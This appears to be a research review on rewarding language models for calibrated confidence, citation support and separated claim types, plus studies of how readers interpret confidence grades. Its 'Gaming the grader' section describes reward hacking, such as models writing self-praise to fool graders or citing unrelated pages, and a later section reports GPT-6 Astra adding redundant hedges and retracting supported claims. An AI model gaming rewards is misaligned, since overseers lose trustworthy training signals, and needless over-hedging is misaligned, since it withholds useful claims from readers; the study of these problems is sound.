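| Model | Reward | Correct | ECE | AUROC |
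|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answer quality only | 37.0% | 0.518 | 0.552 |
| | Damani's | 36.7% | 0.188 | 0.682 |
| | DualStake | 37.5% | 0.178 | 0.712 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Answer quality only | 36.6% | 0.480 | 0.644 |
| | Damani's | 36.8% | 0.134 | 0.664 |
| | DualStake | 36.7% | 0.160 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-4B | Answer quality only | 36.0% | 0.567 | 0.660 |
| | Damani's | 32.6% | 0.186 | 0.714 |
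| | DualStake | 35.9% | 0.182 | 0.726 |

DualStake ranked answers better than Damani's reward in all three models, with almost no loss of accuracy. Its ECE was only slightly better for two models and was worse for the third.

The bet doesn't reward honest probabilities, though. For an answer that is either fully right or fully wrong, the expected reward is (2p − 1) × c. If p is above 0.5, the model earns most by stating at least 0.9, and if p is below 0.5, by stating 0.1 or less. The reward therefore favors stating at least 90% for an intent claim with a 60% chance of being true, and 10% or less for an effect claim with a 30% chance. DualStake's good ECE must come from how training proceeds in practice, or from questions whose answers are mostly clear-cut. Longer training might push the stated confidences toward the extremes.

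Xu and colleagues report that limiting c to the range from 0.1 to 0.9 helped a great deal. But their figures for the main version without this limit are identical to those for training with no calibration reward, which may be an error in the table.

### Confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for a second number, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. They start with Damani's reward. If the answer is right, they subtract a penalty for any gap between confidence in the answer and confidence in the reasoning. If the answer is wrong, they subtract a penalty that grows with confidence in the reasoning. They trained three models on mathematics and tested them on mathematics and six other datasets:

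| Model | Reward | Maths, correct | Maths, ECE | Other tasks, correct | Other tasks, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| | Damani's | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| | Damani's | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |
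| Llama-8B | Correctness only | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| | Damani's | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

Models trained with RL-ARC were better calibrated in every comparison than models trained with Damani's reward, and they lost less accuracy. Llama trained with RL-ARC still lost almost 3 percentage points of accuracy on mathematics.

Part of the gain may come from a general push toward caution. If both added penalties have a weight of 1, the expected reward is highest when confidence in the answer is

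p / (1 + p(1 − p))

For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the best number to state is 48%. A smaller weight gives a smaller shift, but the best number stays below the chance of being right as long as both penalties apply. This helps a model that starts out overconfident, but it could make a well-calibrated model too cautious, for example about who leaked the emails.

### Where the truth labels come from

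All these methods need a way to check whether a claim is true. Damani and colleagues compared answers with a stored text or checked them with a mathematics program. Xu and colleagues counted matching words. Zhang and colleagues had a model check sentences against Wikipedia pages or search results. None of these studies used intent or effect claims with known answers, so their results don't show that a model can learn the right confidence for either type.

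A diagnosis explains what caused a patient's symptoms, but the correct answer to each medical case in Puri and colleagues' study is a list of plausible diagnoses. A model trained on these lists learns how likely a disease is to be listed, which differs from how likely the patient is to have it.

The same problem would affect claims about motives. In the derivation of the reward, p is actually the probability that the grader will mark the claim as right. Suppose the grader accepts any motive that a newspaper has printed. If a printed motive has a 60% chance of being true but a 95% chance of being accepted, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 95%. Its stated confidence would match the grader's acceptance rate exactly but be far higher than the chance that the motive is true.

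Some claims do have true labels. Declassified orders and confessions occasionally settle what an actor wanted, and the hidden roles are known in games such as the spy contest that Quan and colleagues used. Randomized trials can settle some claims about effects, including those about the medical practices in Tayebi Arasteh's study. But such cases are unusual, and a model trained only on them could learn to treat other questions as if they had clear answers too.

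Developers could instead train on occurrence and attribution claims, which are easier to label, and save the few settled intent and effect claims for testing. This is worth trying because Damani and colleagues found gains on unfamiliar tasks. But those tasks were questions with definite answers, and the largest model in any of these studies has about 9 billion parameters.

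## Can citation and rubric rewards teach a model to claim only what its evidence supports?

Calibration rewards need an answer key, and a report about who cut a city's power and why usually has none. Developers who train models to write such reports therefore use a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a weight for each. A second model, the grader, marks the report on every criterion, and the reward is

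score = Σ (weight × mark) / Σ (positive weights)

Suppose a rubric for a report on a power failure gives a weight of 2 to stating when and where it happened, 1 to discussing the cause, and −1 to presenting an accusation as a fact. A report states the time and place fully (a mark of 1) and discusses the cause partly (0.5), but it calls a suspect guilty (1). It scores (2 + 0.5 − 1) / 3 = 0.5. Without the accusation criterion, it would score 0.83, so the model has a reason to avoid presenting accusations as facts only if the rubric includes that criterion.

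### Rubrics that change during training

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained a deep research agent from Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. It first imitated some 16,000 research sessions, most of them by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions followed, and for most questions it worked like this:

1. Before training, a program searches the web, and a model writes initial criteria from the results.
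2. The agent researches the question and writes eight reports.
3. GPT-4.1 compares the eight reports and adds criteria that separate the better ones from the worse ones. Some are negative criteria for bad habits.
4. GPT-4.1 mini marks every report on every criterion.
5. The training algorithm, GRPO, makes reports that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.
6. A program deletes any added criterion on which all eight reports got the same mark. It keeps at most five of the rest, choosing those on which the marks varied most.

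The agent also earned a smaller reward for citations. The grader decides whether the cited extracts support a claim fully (r = 1), partly (r = 0.5) or not at all (r = 0), and whether they are relevant (p = 1) or not (p = 0). The claim then scores 2rp/(r + p). An uncited claim scores 1 if the grader thinks it needs no citation, and 0 otherwise.

| Model | Average of four benchmarks | Citation precision | Citation recall |
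|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 31.9 | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| After imitation | 53.9 | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 65.6 | 90.5 | 71.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 64.9 | 77.4 | 43.1 |

The citation figures come from one benchmark of scientific questions. OpenAI's agent cites whole pages while DR Tulu cites short extracts, so their figures aren't quite comparable.

It is less clear which reward improved the citations. Shao and colleagues split one training run in two at step 650 and continued one copy without the citation reward. At step 1,300, the two copies had almost the same benchmark scores (61.2 without the reward, 60.6 with it). The main run also continued without the reward after step 650, but its citation quality later fell, and the team turned the reward back on for the last 650 of 4,000 steps. The rubric reward may maintain citation quality on its own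 for a while, but not indefinitely.

### Citations that lead to the answer

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, used questions that do have an answer key but take several searches to solve. An invented example is "Which town's mayor, who once ran a bus company founded in 1931, lost an election a month after a leak?" A model splits the question into statements about unnamed things, here the town, the mayor and the company. A statement counts only if it passes three checks:

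1. The agent's final response names everything the statement refers to.
2. The pages that the response cites support the statement with those names filled in.
3. The statement connects to the final answer through other supported statements. The company's founding date counts because the company leads to the mayor and the mayor to the town.

The rubric score is the share of statements that pass. A wrong final answer earns nothing. A right one earns 0.7, plus up to 0.3 depending on how its rubric score compares with the best in its group. The team removed parts of this reward in turn and retrained a model with 4 billion parameters. Averaged over four benchmarks, the share of right answers was:

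| Reward | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Full reward | 36.6% |
| Without the check for names | 34.3% |
| Without the check for a connection to the answer | 31.9% |
| Right answers only, no rubric | 28.7% |
| Rubric score also added for wrong answers | 27.1% |

Training for right answers alone taught a larger version of the agent to take shortcuts. On questions that all versions could handle, which had about 10 statements each, the pages it cited supported 5.3 statements on average, down from 6.2 before reinforcement learning. With the full reward, the number rose to 6.6. People checked the grader on ten of the agent's attempts and agreed with 95.1% of its 164 decisions about support.

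These questions can't teach an agent to admit that evidence is missing, because every statement in them is true and some web page confirms it. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method depends on how the questions were built and may not transfer directly to open-ended ones. But the connection check would suit claims that depend on each other. For example, a grader could refuse credit for a claim about group X's motive unless the report also supported the claim that group X did it.

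### Evidence before questions

A rubric written for an existing question may omit things that a good report should cover. *DEEPRUBRIC* therefore starts from the evidence. A model splits a topic into narrower questions, up to three levels down, and keeps only those that documents in its collection can answer. It then works back up this "evidence tree", writing one research question and about seven criteria that match it. A second model checked each question and its criteria as a pair, revising 91.5% of the pairs and discarding 7.9%.

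The resulting agent, also built on Qwen3-8B, averaged 68.3 on three benchmarks, compared with 68.2 for a DR Tulu version that had used about 13 times as many GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. In a shorter run of 75 steps, the researchers kept the questions the same and changed the rubrics:

| Rubrics | Average score |
|---|---|
| Evidence tree, checked and revised | 67.1 |
| Evidence tree, unrevised | 65.6 |
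| Written from the question alone | 64.8 |
| Written from the question and a web-style search of the collection | 63.3 |

The last two rows conflict with Shao and colleagues' results, where rubrics based on a search did better than rubrics written from the question alone (56.7 against 55.6). Searching may not help much by itself.

*DEEPRUBRIC* also tests its rubrics directly. The researchers took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each, such as names, dates and negations, with plausible errors. The grader failed to score the original above the altered copy in 46 cases with the evidence-tree rubrics and in 99 with search-based rubrics. They could run the same test by deleting "probably" or changing "was associated with" to "caused", but they don't describe making changes like these.

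*Dr.Credit* uses the same training data and also rewards each search step for the new support it finds for a criterion. Its agent averaged 61.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 58.2 when only the final report was rewarded. Finding a page that repeats an earlier one should add little reward, which might discourage an agent from collecting copies of one anonymous post. But a grader that looks only for new points could miss independent confirmation, which also deserves credit.

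### What the criteria pay for

The citation reward is lenient toward statements that claim more than their sources support. *DEEPRUBRIC* adapts the reward from DR Tulu and includes the grader's instructions, which count a statement as "fully supported" if the source backs "most information" in it. A statement that contradicts a small part of its source can still count as partly supported, which gives it a score of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67. So "Group X attacked the plant", with a link to an article about a police accusation, could earn two-thirds of the points or all of them.

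Rubrics can reward such claims more than citation scoring penalizes them. In DEEPRUBRIC's reward, the rubric counts for 50% and citations for 20%, and 60% of the citation part depends on support. About three of the seven rubric criteria ask for reasoning, such as a comparison or a conclusion. Suppose a careful conclusion gets 2 marks out of 4 because it leaves the question open, and a bold one gets 4. If the criteria have equal weights, the bold conclusion adds 0.5 × 0.5 / 7 ≈ 0.036 to the reward. If the report has 40 cited claims and the support for this one drops from full to partial, the reward loses only 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.33 / 40 ≈ 0.001, about 1/36 of the gain.

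This calculation assumes that graders prefer bold conclusions, which nobody seems to have measured for these rubrics. The wording of some criteria makes such a preference plausible. *Dr. Bench* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, grades reports on whether they show "independent judgment" and "deep understanding", offer recommendations, and avoid "simply repeating existing conclusions". It also checks for sufficient evidence, but a grader could judge the evidence sufficient for the report as a whole and overlook one inflated claim.

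Criteria that name specific facts can also penalize a model for claiming only what its evidence supports. More than half of DR Tulu's criteria require a report to state particular things, not just cover a topic. If a criterion requires a report to state that group X attacked the plant, a model that reports only an accusation loses points. Shao and colleagues had a model with web search check such criteria, and it found almost all of them correct. But they told it not to lower the score for facts it couldn't verify, and claims about motives often can't be verified.

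In a test by Singha Roy and colleagues, most of the main conclusions in DR Tulu's reports on one set of questions were too strong, despite the model's high citation precision elsewhere. Nobody seems to have run that test on the model before reinforcement learning, so the training may have raised the share of conclusions that were too strong, lowered it or left it unchanged.

One of the reports that Shao and colleagues print shows how this can happen. The agent was asked how a variant of the gene CACNA1A causes disease. It wrote that it had found no direct laboratory tests of the variant, and it called a toxic gain of function "the most consistent explanation". A few lines later, under "Practical implication", it wrote that in some clinical contexts the variant "should be considered to confer" that effect. Shao and colleagues chose this report as an example that met their criterion for evidence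 synthesis, which asks for a statement about how several sources relate.

### Criteria against overstatement

Published criteria against overstatement exist, mostly for evaluating reports. *DEER* (2025) includes a criterion that all claims follow from the evidence and reasoning presented, without logical leaps. *RubricAtlas* (2026) has one rule about overstated causal claims and another about whether a conclusion's scope and certainty are supported. Under the scope and certainty rule, two graders largely agreed about which agents did worse overall (a correlation of 0.91). But their agreement on individual questions was poor for every rule, with a kappa of at most 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That may be enough to compare products, but it is a weak basis for reinforcement learning, which depends on telling apart several answers to the same question.

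Criteria used in training rarely address the problem directly. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) includes a sample rubric for a report on network failures, with "error criteria" for wrong explanations, bare lists and irrelevant content. The closest example is in DR Tulu, whose instructions for writing new criteria include a sample negative criterion for a report that "conflates correlation with causation", but Shao and colleagues don't say how often GPT-4.1 wrote similar criteria.

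DR Tulu's procedure would also drop such a criterion if all eight reports treated a correlation as a cause, because they would all get the same mark. Even when at least one report is more careful and the criterion is kept, the rubric grader sees only the question, the report and the criterion. Without the sources, it can detect a contradiction within the report, but not whether the agent dropped a source's hedge while reading.

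### Gaming the grader

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias covers things that graders reward for bad reasons, such as length and claims that the answer is good. Reward hacking raises the bias without improving the quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the grader. This is particularly dangerous for confidence levels, because a sentence like "We have high confidence, based on several independent sources" could raise the score without any evidence behind it.

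*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific rubrics and had a stronger grader mark the answers too. The models learned to satisfy the training grader without writing better answers. Ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step made it harder for them to do this. The method helps only if the rubric has the right criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of model-written rubrics that omitted something essential, so a poor answer earned full marks.

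Research agents also game their rewards. When Zhang and colleagues stopped checking whether findings were connected to the answer, their agent learned to find things that matched individual statements but were unrelated to the answer. They also count at most 20 cited pages, because an agent could otherwise cite everything it had opened. Shao and colleagues mention that an agent could raise its citation precision by copying passages word for word, and they suggest criteria that penalize this. Copying preserves a source's hedges, though, so a developer who discourages it needs another way to preserve them.

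A high training score can be misleading too. A version of DR Tulu that skipped the imitation stage earned the highest reward in training but did much worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suspect that it learned the preferences of GPT-4.1 mini, though differences between the training and benchmark rubrics could also explain the result.

### A recipe for the four claim types

The recipe below is a design assembled from parts that researchers have tested separately. Nobody has tested the whole.

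1. **Collect events with uneven evidence.** Each event comes with a folder of documents that support some claim types well and others poorly or not at all. Removing documents creates more cases. The gaps have to vary. If no folder ever contained evidence of a motive, the model would learn "the motive is unknown" as a stock phrase, so some folders need a confession or a written order. People label how strong a claim of each type the documents justify.
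2. **Write paired examples.** Both examples in a pair use the same folder but ask different questions, such as who cut a cable and, if that person did it, why. Other pairs keep the question and add one document. A threatening letter from the suspect should strengthen the claim about motive, and perhaps the one about the culprit, but not the one about effect.
3. **Fine-tune on separated answers.** The model imitates answers that treat each claim type in its own sentence. DEEPRUBRIC's agent learned its basic format from only 200 examples. Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEM*, had their agent match evidence to criteria in a review stage before writing, and that stage would be a natural place to fill in a record for each claim.
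4. **Reward source, hedge and scope.** The grader reads the whole folder and scores each claim type separately. *Veri-R1* (2025) describes a useful rule for fact-checking: a verdict of "support" or "refute" earns full credit only if the model also found all the necessary evidence.
5. **Penalize overstatement and needless omission.** The list of questions is fixed in advance, so the model can't avoid a hard one or pad its answer with easy facts.
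6. **Check with a different grader.** Developers should use a stronger grader, people, and events unlike those in training. Where the truth later becomes known, they can add a calibration reward for the stated probabilities.

### A worked example

A user asks what happened to a city's power supply on Sunday, who did it, why, and what effect it had. The folder contains this evidence:

- The grid operator reports that somebody sawed through a power cable on Sunday night.
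- Police suspect a former contractor, whose access card opened the site's gate an hour earlier.
- The ambulance service received twice as many calls as on the previous Sunday. A storm hit the city the same night.
- Nothing in the folder concerns a motive.

A merged answer might be:

> A vengeful former contractor cut a power cable on Sunday night, doubling the number of ambulance calls.

A separated answer would be:

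> Somebody cut a power cable on Sunday night, according to the grid operator. Police suspect a former contractor, whose access card opened the gate an hour earlier. The documents contain no evidence of a motive. The ambulance service received twice as many calls as on the previous Sunday, but there was also a storm, so the power cut may or may not have contributed.

The grader places each claim on a scale of strength: 0 for no evidence, 1 for possible, 2 for likely and 3 for established. A claim that matches the evidence earns 2 points, plus 1 for naming the source (or saying that the documents don't address the question) and 1 for the right scope. A claim one level too weak earns 1 point instead of 2, and a weaker one earns 0, but both can still earn the source and scope points. A claim that is too strong loses 1 point per level and can't earn the source or scope points. Skipping a question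 scores 0.

| Claim type | Evidence justifies | Merged answer | Points | Separated answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 3 | 3, no source | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Intent | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 4 |
| Effect | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | | −4 | | 16 |

An answer with only the separated version's first sentence would score 4, more than the merged answer but 12 points less than the full separated version, so leaving out the rest would lower the score. DR Tulu's citation reward would differ much less between the merged and separated answers. If the grader treated the merged answer as one partly supported claim, that answer would get 0.67, compared with 1 for a fully supported claim.

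The chosen penalties make the model cautious. Suppose it can't tell whether the evidence makes the contractor's guilt possible or likely, and q is the chance that "likely" is justified. If the claim's source and scope are right, writing "possible" scores 4(1 − q) + 3q = 4 − q on average, and writing "likely" scores 4q − (1 − q) = 5q − 1. "Likely" scores higher only if q is above 5/6 (about 83%). That threshold seems reasonable for an accusation against a person but may be too cautious for a harmless fact. If a claim one level too weak scored 0, the threshold would fall to 56%.

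The labels are probably the weakest part. Two careful people might disagree about whether an access card makes the contractor's guilt possible or likely, and the model would learn whatever convention the labelers adopted. The score also measures how well the folder supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Even if the contractor had lost the card months earlier, the separated answer would still have been right given what was in the folder.

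### Which parts have evidence behind them

| Part of the recipe | Closest test | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Damani and colleagues trained on questions with key paragraphs removed | Removing evidence for one claim type at a time |
| Same evidence, different question | Kong and Li tested whether models' internal states tell such questions apart | Training on the pairs |
| Imitating good answers | Shao and colleagues and *DEEPRUBRIC* began this way | Answers separated by claim type |
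| Linking claims to cited evidence | Zhang and colleagues showed a gain from each check | Claims that deserve a hedge |
| Keeping qualifiers | Magomere and colleagues included this in a reward for splitting sentences | The same reward for whole reports |
| Penalizing overstatement | Singha Roy and colleagues measured it in finished reports | Using that score as a reward |

The imitation stage may already teach some caution. In that stage, DR Tulu imitated sessions produced by GPT-5, which Shao and colleagues had told to acknowledge uncertainty and to say when evidence was thin or sources disagreed. They don't report whether the agent still did this after 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A developer could easily check by running the same overstatement test on the model before and after those steps.

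Nobody seems to have published a system trained on all four claim types together, though such work could exist under other names. *Thomson* (2026) comes closest in one respect. Its training for deep research combines expert-written rubrics with a factuality reward, which checks a report's claims against the evidence and each other and records which claims support which. A developer could extend that record to mark that a claim about motive depends on a claim about the culprit, and then test whether the model stops asserting the motive when the evidence for the culprit is removed.

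## Do readers use separate confidence levels, and what does hedging cost?

Readers may remember only that a story sounded true, even if an assistant learns to write that a foreign service very likely leaked the mayor's emails but that the leak probably didn't decide the election. Intelligence agencies have struggled with this problem for fifty years. Their experience and later experiments suggest that readers can use a stated likelihood but often misread a separate grade for analytic confidence.

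### Two grades at the intelligence agencies

In January 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began printing two grades beside judgments in some of its reports. A percentage gave the probability that the judgment was right, and a letter from A to C gave the analyst's confidence in the sources. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces the experiment to Pentagon officials who were tired of phrases such as "it is believed", and to a director who wondered why his analysts couldn't use percentages as weather forecasters did.

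At the end of the trial, the agency surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, but they showed little enthusiasm for the letters. In July the agency kept the percentages and dropped the letters. The survey doesn't show whether readers understood the grades, because it covered only what they liked and only about a sixth of them answered. Those who favored percentages said the numbers gave them more confidence in the agency's judgments, which is an advantage only if the judgments were good.

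The percentages lasted until at least August 1977 and probably about two years longer. Marchio thinks one of the main reasons they disappeared was that the officials who had pushed for them left. Few others seem to have missed them. None of the 97 producers and readers of intelligence interviewed for a 1977 study mentioned such experiments as an example to follow. Some analysts had worried that a percentage would make a hunch look precise, and one recalled that the agency hadn't consistently tracked whether its judgments came true.

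American agencies now rate analytic confidence as high, moderate or low. Researchers at the National Intelligence University reviewed this practice in a 2019 paper, later released by ODNI (2024). They found that agencies used different criteria for the three levels and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. Senior readers were confused when a likelihood and a confidence level appeared in the same sentence. In 2013 a senior official ordered analysts to state the two separately, and the rule became part of Directive 203 in 2015, but the confusion continued. The researchers asked whether the agencies should improve their guidance, rebuild the scale, replace it or do nothing.

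They also consider it nonsensical to say that a country will "almost certainly" invade its neighbor tomorrow but that the analysts have low confidence in this judgment. Yet *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes a similar real case. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden told President Bush that a site in Syria was surely part of a weapons program. But he couldn't find the rest of the program, so he could offer the judgment only with low confidence. By Hayden's account, that was why Bush decided not to bomb the site.

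The two examples differ in what else the analysts know. General knowledge about Syria could make one explanation of the site far more probable than any other, even without direct evidence. But an analyst probably couldn't be almost sure of an invasion tomorrow without good evidence of the plan. An assistant that combines a high likelihood with low confidence should therefore say where the high likelihood comes from.

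### How people read the grades

Words such as "very likely" mean different things to different people. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) point out in *Verbal probabilities* that readers often ignore keys that translate these words into numbers. Putting the number in the text works better than relying on the word. In an experiment with 1,202 people by Mandel and Irwin (2023), readers given numbers, with or without words, interpreted probabilities more consistently with the official scale and were better at telling low probabilities from high ones than readers given words alone.

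Confidence levels are harder to use. Suppose an analyst puts the probability that a foreign service leaked the emails at about 85%. Low confidence should widen a reader's range, say to 60–95%, without necessarily moving its center much. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, found that confidence terms affected people's estimates more than the width of people's ranges, which means readers took "low confidence" to mean "less likely". The two experiments had 481 and 624 participants, and the 41 intelligence analysts among them made the same mistake.

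Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, tried to correct this mistake with better formats. Participants read about three military operations and said whether they would approve or delay them. Adding numerical ranges, or a key to the probability words, helped them interpret likelihood but not confidence. In a third experiment, with 510 people, telling participants why the analyst was uncertain made their approval of an operation follow the confidence level more closely.

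Friedman and Zeckhauser are more optimistic. They divide confidence into three parts, which for the claim about the foreign service might look like this:

| Part of confidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Reliability of the evidence | Most of it comes from one source. |
| Range of reasonable opinion | Careful analysts put the probability anywhere from 60% to 95%. |
| Responsiveness to new information | Server logs due next week could settle the question. |

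In the first experiment, each part separately affected how national security professionals evaluated a decision. In the second, people without national security experience could tell the parts apart when making political forecasts. These findings may be compatible with the other results, because a phrase like "most of it comes from one source" gives a reader much more information than "moderate confidence" does.

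Familiarity with a grading system may also help. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed scientists who write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which grade both likelihood and confidence. The scientists correctly gave wider probability ranges for a finding with "medium confidence" than for one with "high confidence". But their ranges only partly matched the official ones, and in earlier interviews some authors had treated likelihood and confidence as interchangeable.

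### Longer explanations

The readers in these studies saw judgments written by people, or made to look that way. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) instead examines what 301 people infer from a language model's explanations. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities and didn't show to participants.

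The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Participants' estimates, based on ordinary explanations, reached only 0.59 to 0.60. On multiple-choice questions, participants mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better judges. The AUROC was 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", and 0.54 with a long explanation, which isn't a meaningful difference. A report that keeps claims separate has to be longer than one that merges them, and the additional length could raise readers' trust in the weak claims along with the strong ones, though nobody has tested this on whole reports.

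Hedges lowered people's confidence, and they helped when they were accurate. Steyvers and colleagues selected responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when it was low. With these responses, people's estimates of whether the model was right were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. People's own answers to the questions were no more accurate, since knowing that a model is probably wrong doesn't reveal the right answer. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-4o, are old, and more recent ones often use hedging words that don't match their internal confidence.

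### Labels throughout a report

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment from that year to a report with confidence attached to each claim. The researchers asked 18 people to check AI-written texts, such as biographies and accounts of historical events, before passing them to a teammate. Each person could check only five things per text. One version labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, ranked specific doubts and gave reasons for each and advice on how to check it.

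| Average result | Label on every sentence | Ranked list of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on something that was correct, of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Time taken | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Correct verdicts | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The difference in verdicts wasn't statistically significant. Participants said the labels often marked too many sentences and left them to work out where to start. One thought labels could be enough for dates and names, but found the list more useful for causal relationships. Another noticed that a single sentence about somebody's legal career contained several claims that needed separate checks. But six people worried that the list broke up their reading or drew their attention away from everything it didn't mention.

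The experiment had no condition without both labels and U-Lens, so the results don't show that labels are useless. U-Lens also differed from the labels in several ways, so Mei and colleagues can't say how much of the gain came from the ranking. Still, an assistant that grades 40 claims should probably also show the reader which three to check first.

A general disclaimer gives even less guidance. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) tested disclaimers attached to AI advice. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 over 378 responses, and participants generally found the advice credible whichever disclaimer they saw.

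### When every sentence has a hedge

Suppose an assistant writes that the mayor's emails may have been leaked, that a foreign service may have leaked them, that it may have wanted to unseat the mayor, and that the leak may have changed the election result. None of these claims is overstated, but because all four use "may", a reader can't tell the one that is 98% likely to be true from the one that is 30% likely.

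Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar habit in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*. They asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, with the goal of making the paragraphs hold up under peer review. A separate model then counted the qualifications that had no support in the original paragraph and recorded whether each original claim survived. A claim was "softened" if the revision weakened it or limited it to the tested settings, and "retracted" if the revision said that it did not hold or had not been shown.

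| Writer | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |

How much GPT-6 Astra qualified a paragraph depended heavily on the request. When the researchers asked it only to polish the paragraph, it added almost no qualifications. In a comparison of other requests, its rate of adding them was 0.77 for a paragraph that would survive peer review and 0.61 for a scientifically accurate one. The rate was still 0.39 when they asked, in effect, for each claim to be as strong as the evidence warrants, which is close to what a developer would tell a research assistant. The model retreated further from the authors' claims when it reviewed its own work. After one round of self-criticism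 and revision, it had retracted 25% of them, compared with only 1% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Some of this caution was justified. Two doctoral students read the full papers and judged 58 claims from GPT-6 Astra's revisions, most of which the counting model had marked as retracted. They labeled a claim "supported" if the paper's results backed it as stated, "overstated" if the results backed only a weaker version, "contradicted" if the results refuted it, and "interpretation" if it explained a result without the evidence settling the matter. Both students thought that the model had changed 48 of the claims:

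| Label both students gave the claim | Claims changed | Both called the change warranted | Both called it unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Overstated or contradicted | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Interpretation | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| No agreed label | 9 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-6 Astra was therefore mostly right to change the claims in this sample, though it saw only one paragraph of each paper. The students disagreed most about interpretations, a category that would often include a research assistant's claims about motives and effects.

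The added qualifications were less useful. The students judged 60 of them, from three models, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. A redundant qualification is accurate but gives a careful reader no new information, often because the authors had already limited the claim.

When Liao and colleagues had another model delete only the qualifications from revised paragraphs, two AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points out of 10. The drop was larger when the deletions were longer, so some of it may reflect lost content. Four people read a mix of GPT-6 Astra's polished paragraphs and versions that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns, but never both versions of the same paragraph. They rated the versions that addressed concerns harder to read (5.05 against 5.75 out of 7 for ease) and thought the authors sounded less certain (3.38 against 4.35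 out of 5). They answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the test was too easy to show whether hedging impairs understanding.

The result comes from only four readers, but it is a warning for anyone who trains a model with an AI grader. A penalty for overstatement could teach the model to add redundant caveats, and a grader like these reviewers would give credit for the same caveat twice. A penalty for claims that are too weak wouldn't prevent this, because a redundant caveat can leave a claim's strength unchanged. Developers could also deduct points for any qualification that can be deleted without losing information.

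### One story in three formats

The story of the mayor's emails shows what the main choices look like. With hedges in prose:

> Someone almost certainly leaked the mayor's emails. A foreign service was very likely responsible. If so, it probably wanted to unseat the mayor. The leak is unlikely to have decided the election.

With a number for each claim:

> Someone leaked the mayor's emails (98%). A foreign service was responsible (85%). If so, it wanted to unseat the mayor (60%). The leak decided the election (30%).

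With one row for each claim type, and invented reasons for the confidence levels:

| Claim | Likelihood | Analytic confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: someone leaked the emails. | Almost certain (98%) | High: server logs show the copying. |
| Attribution: a foreign service did it. | Very likely (85%) | Moderate: most evidence comes from one source. |
| Intent: if so, it wanted to unseat the mayor. | Likely (60%) | Low: only the timing points to this motive. |
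| Effect: the leak decided the election. | Unlikely (30%) | Low: nobody has studied how voters reacted. |

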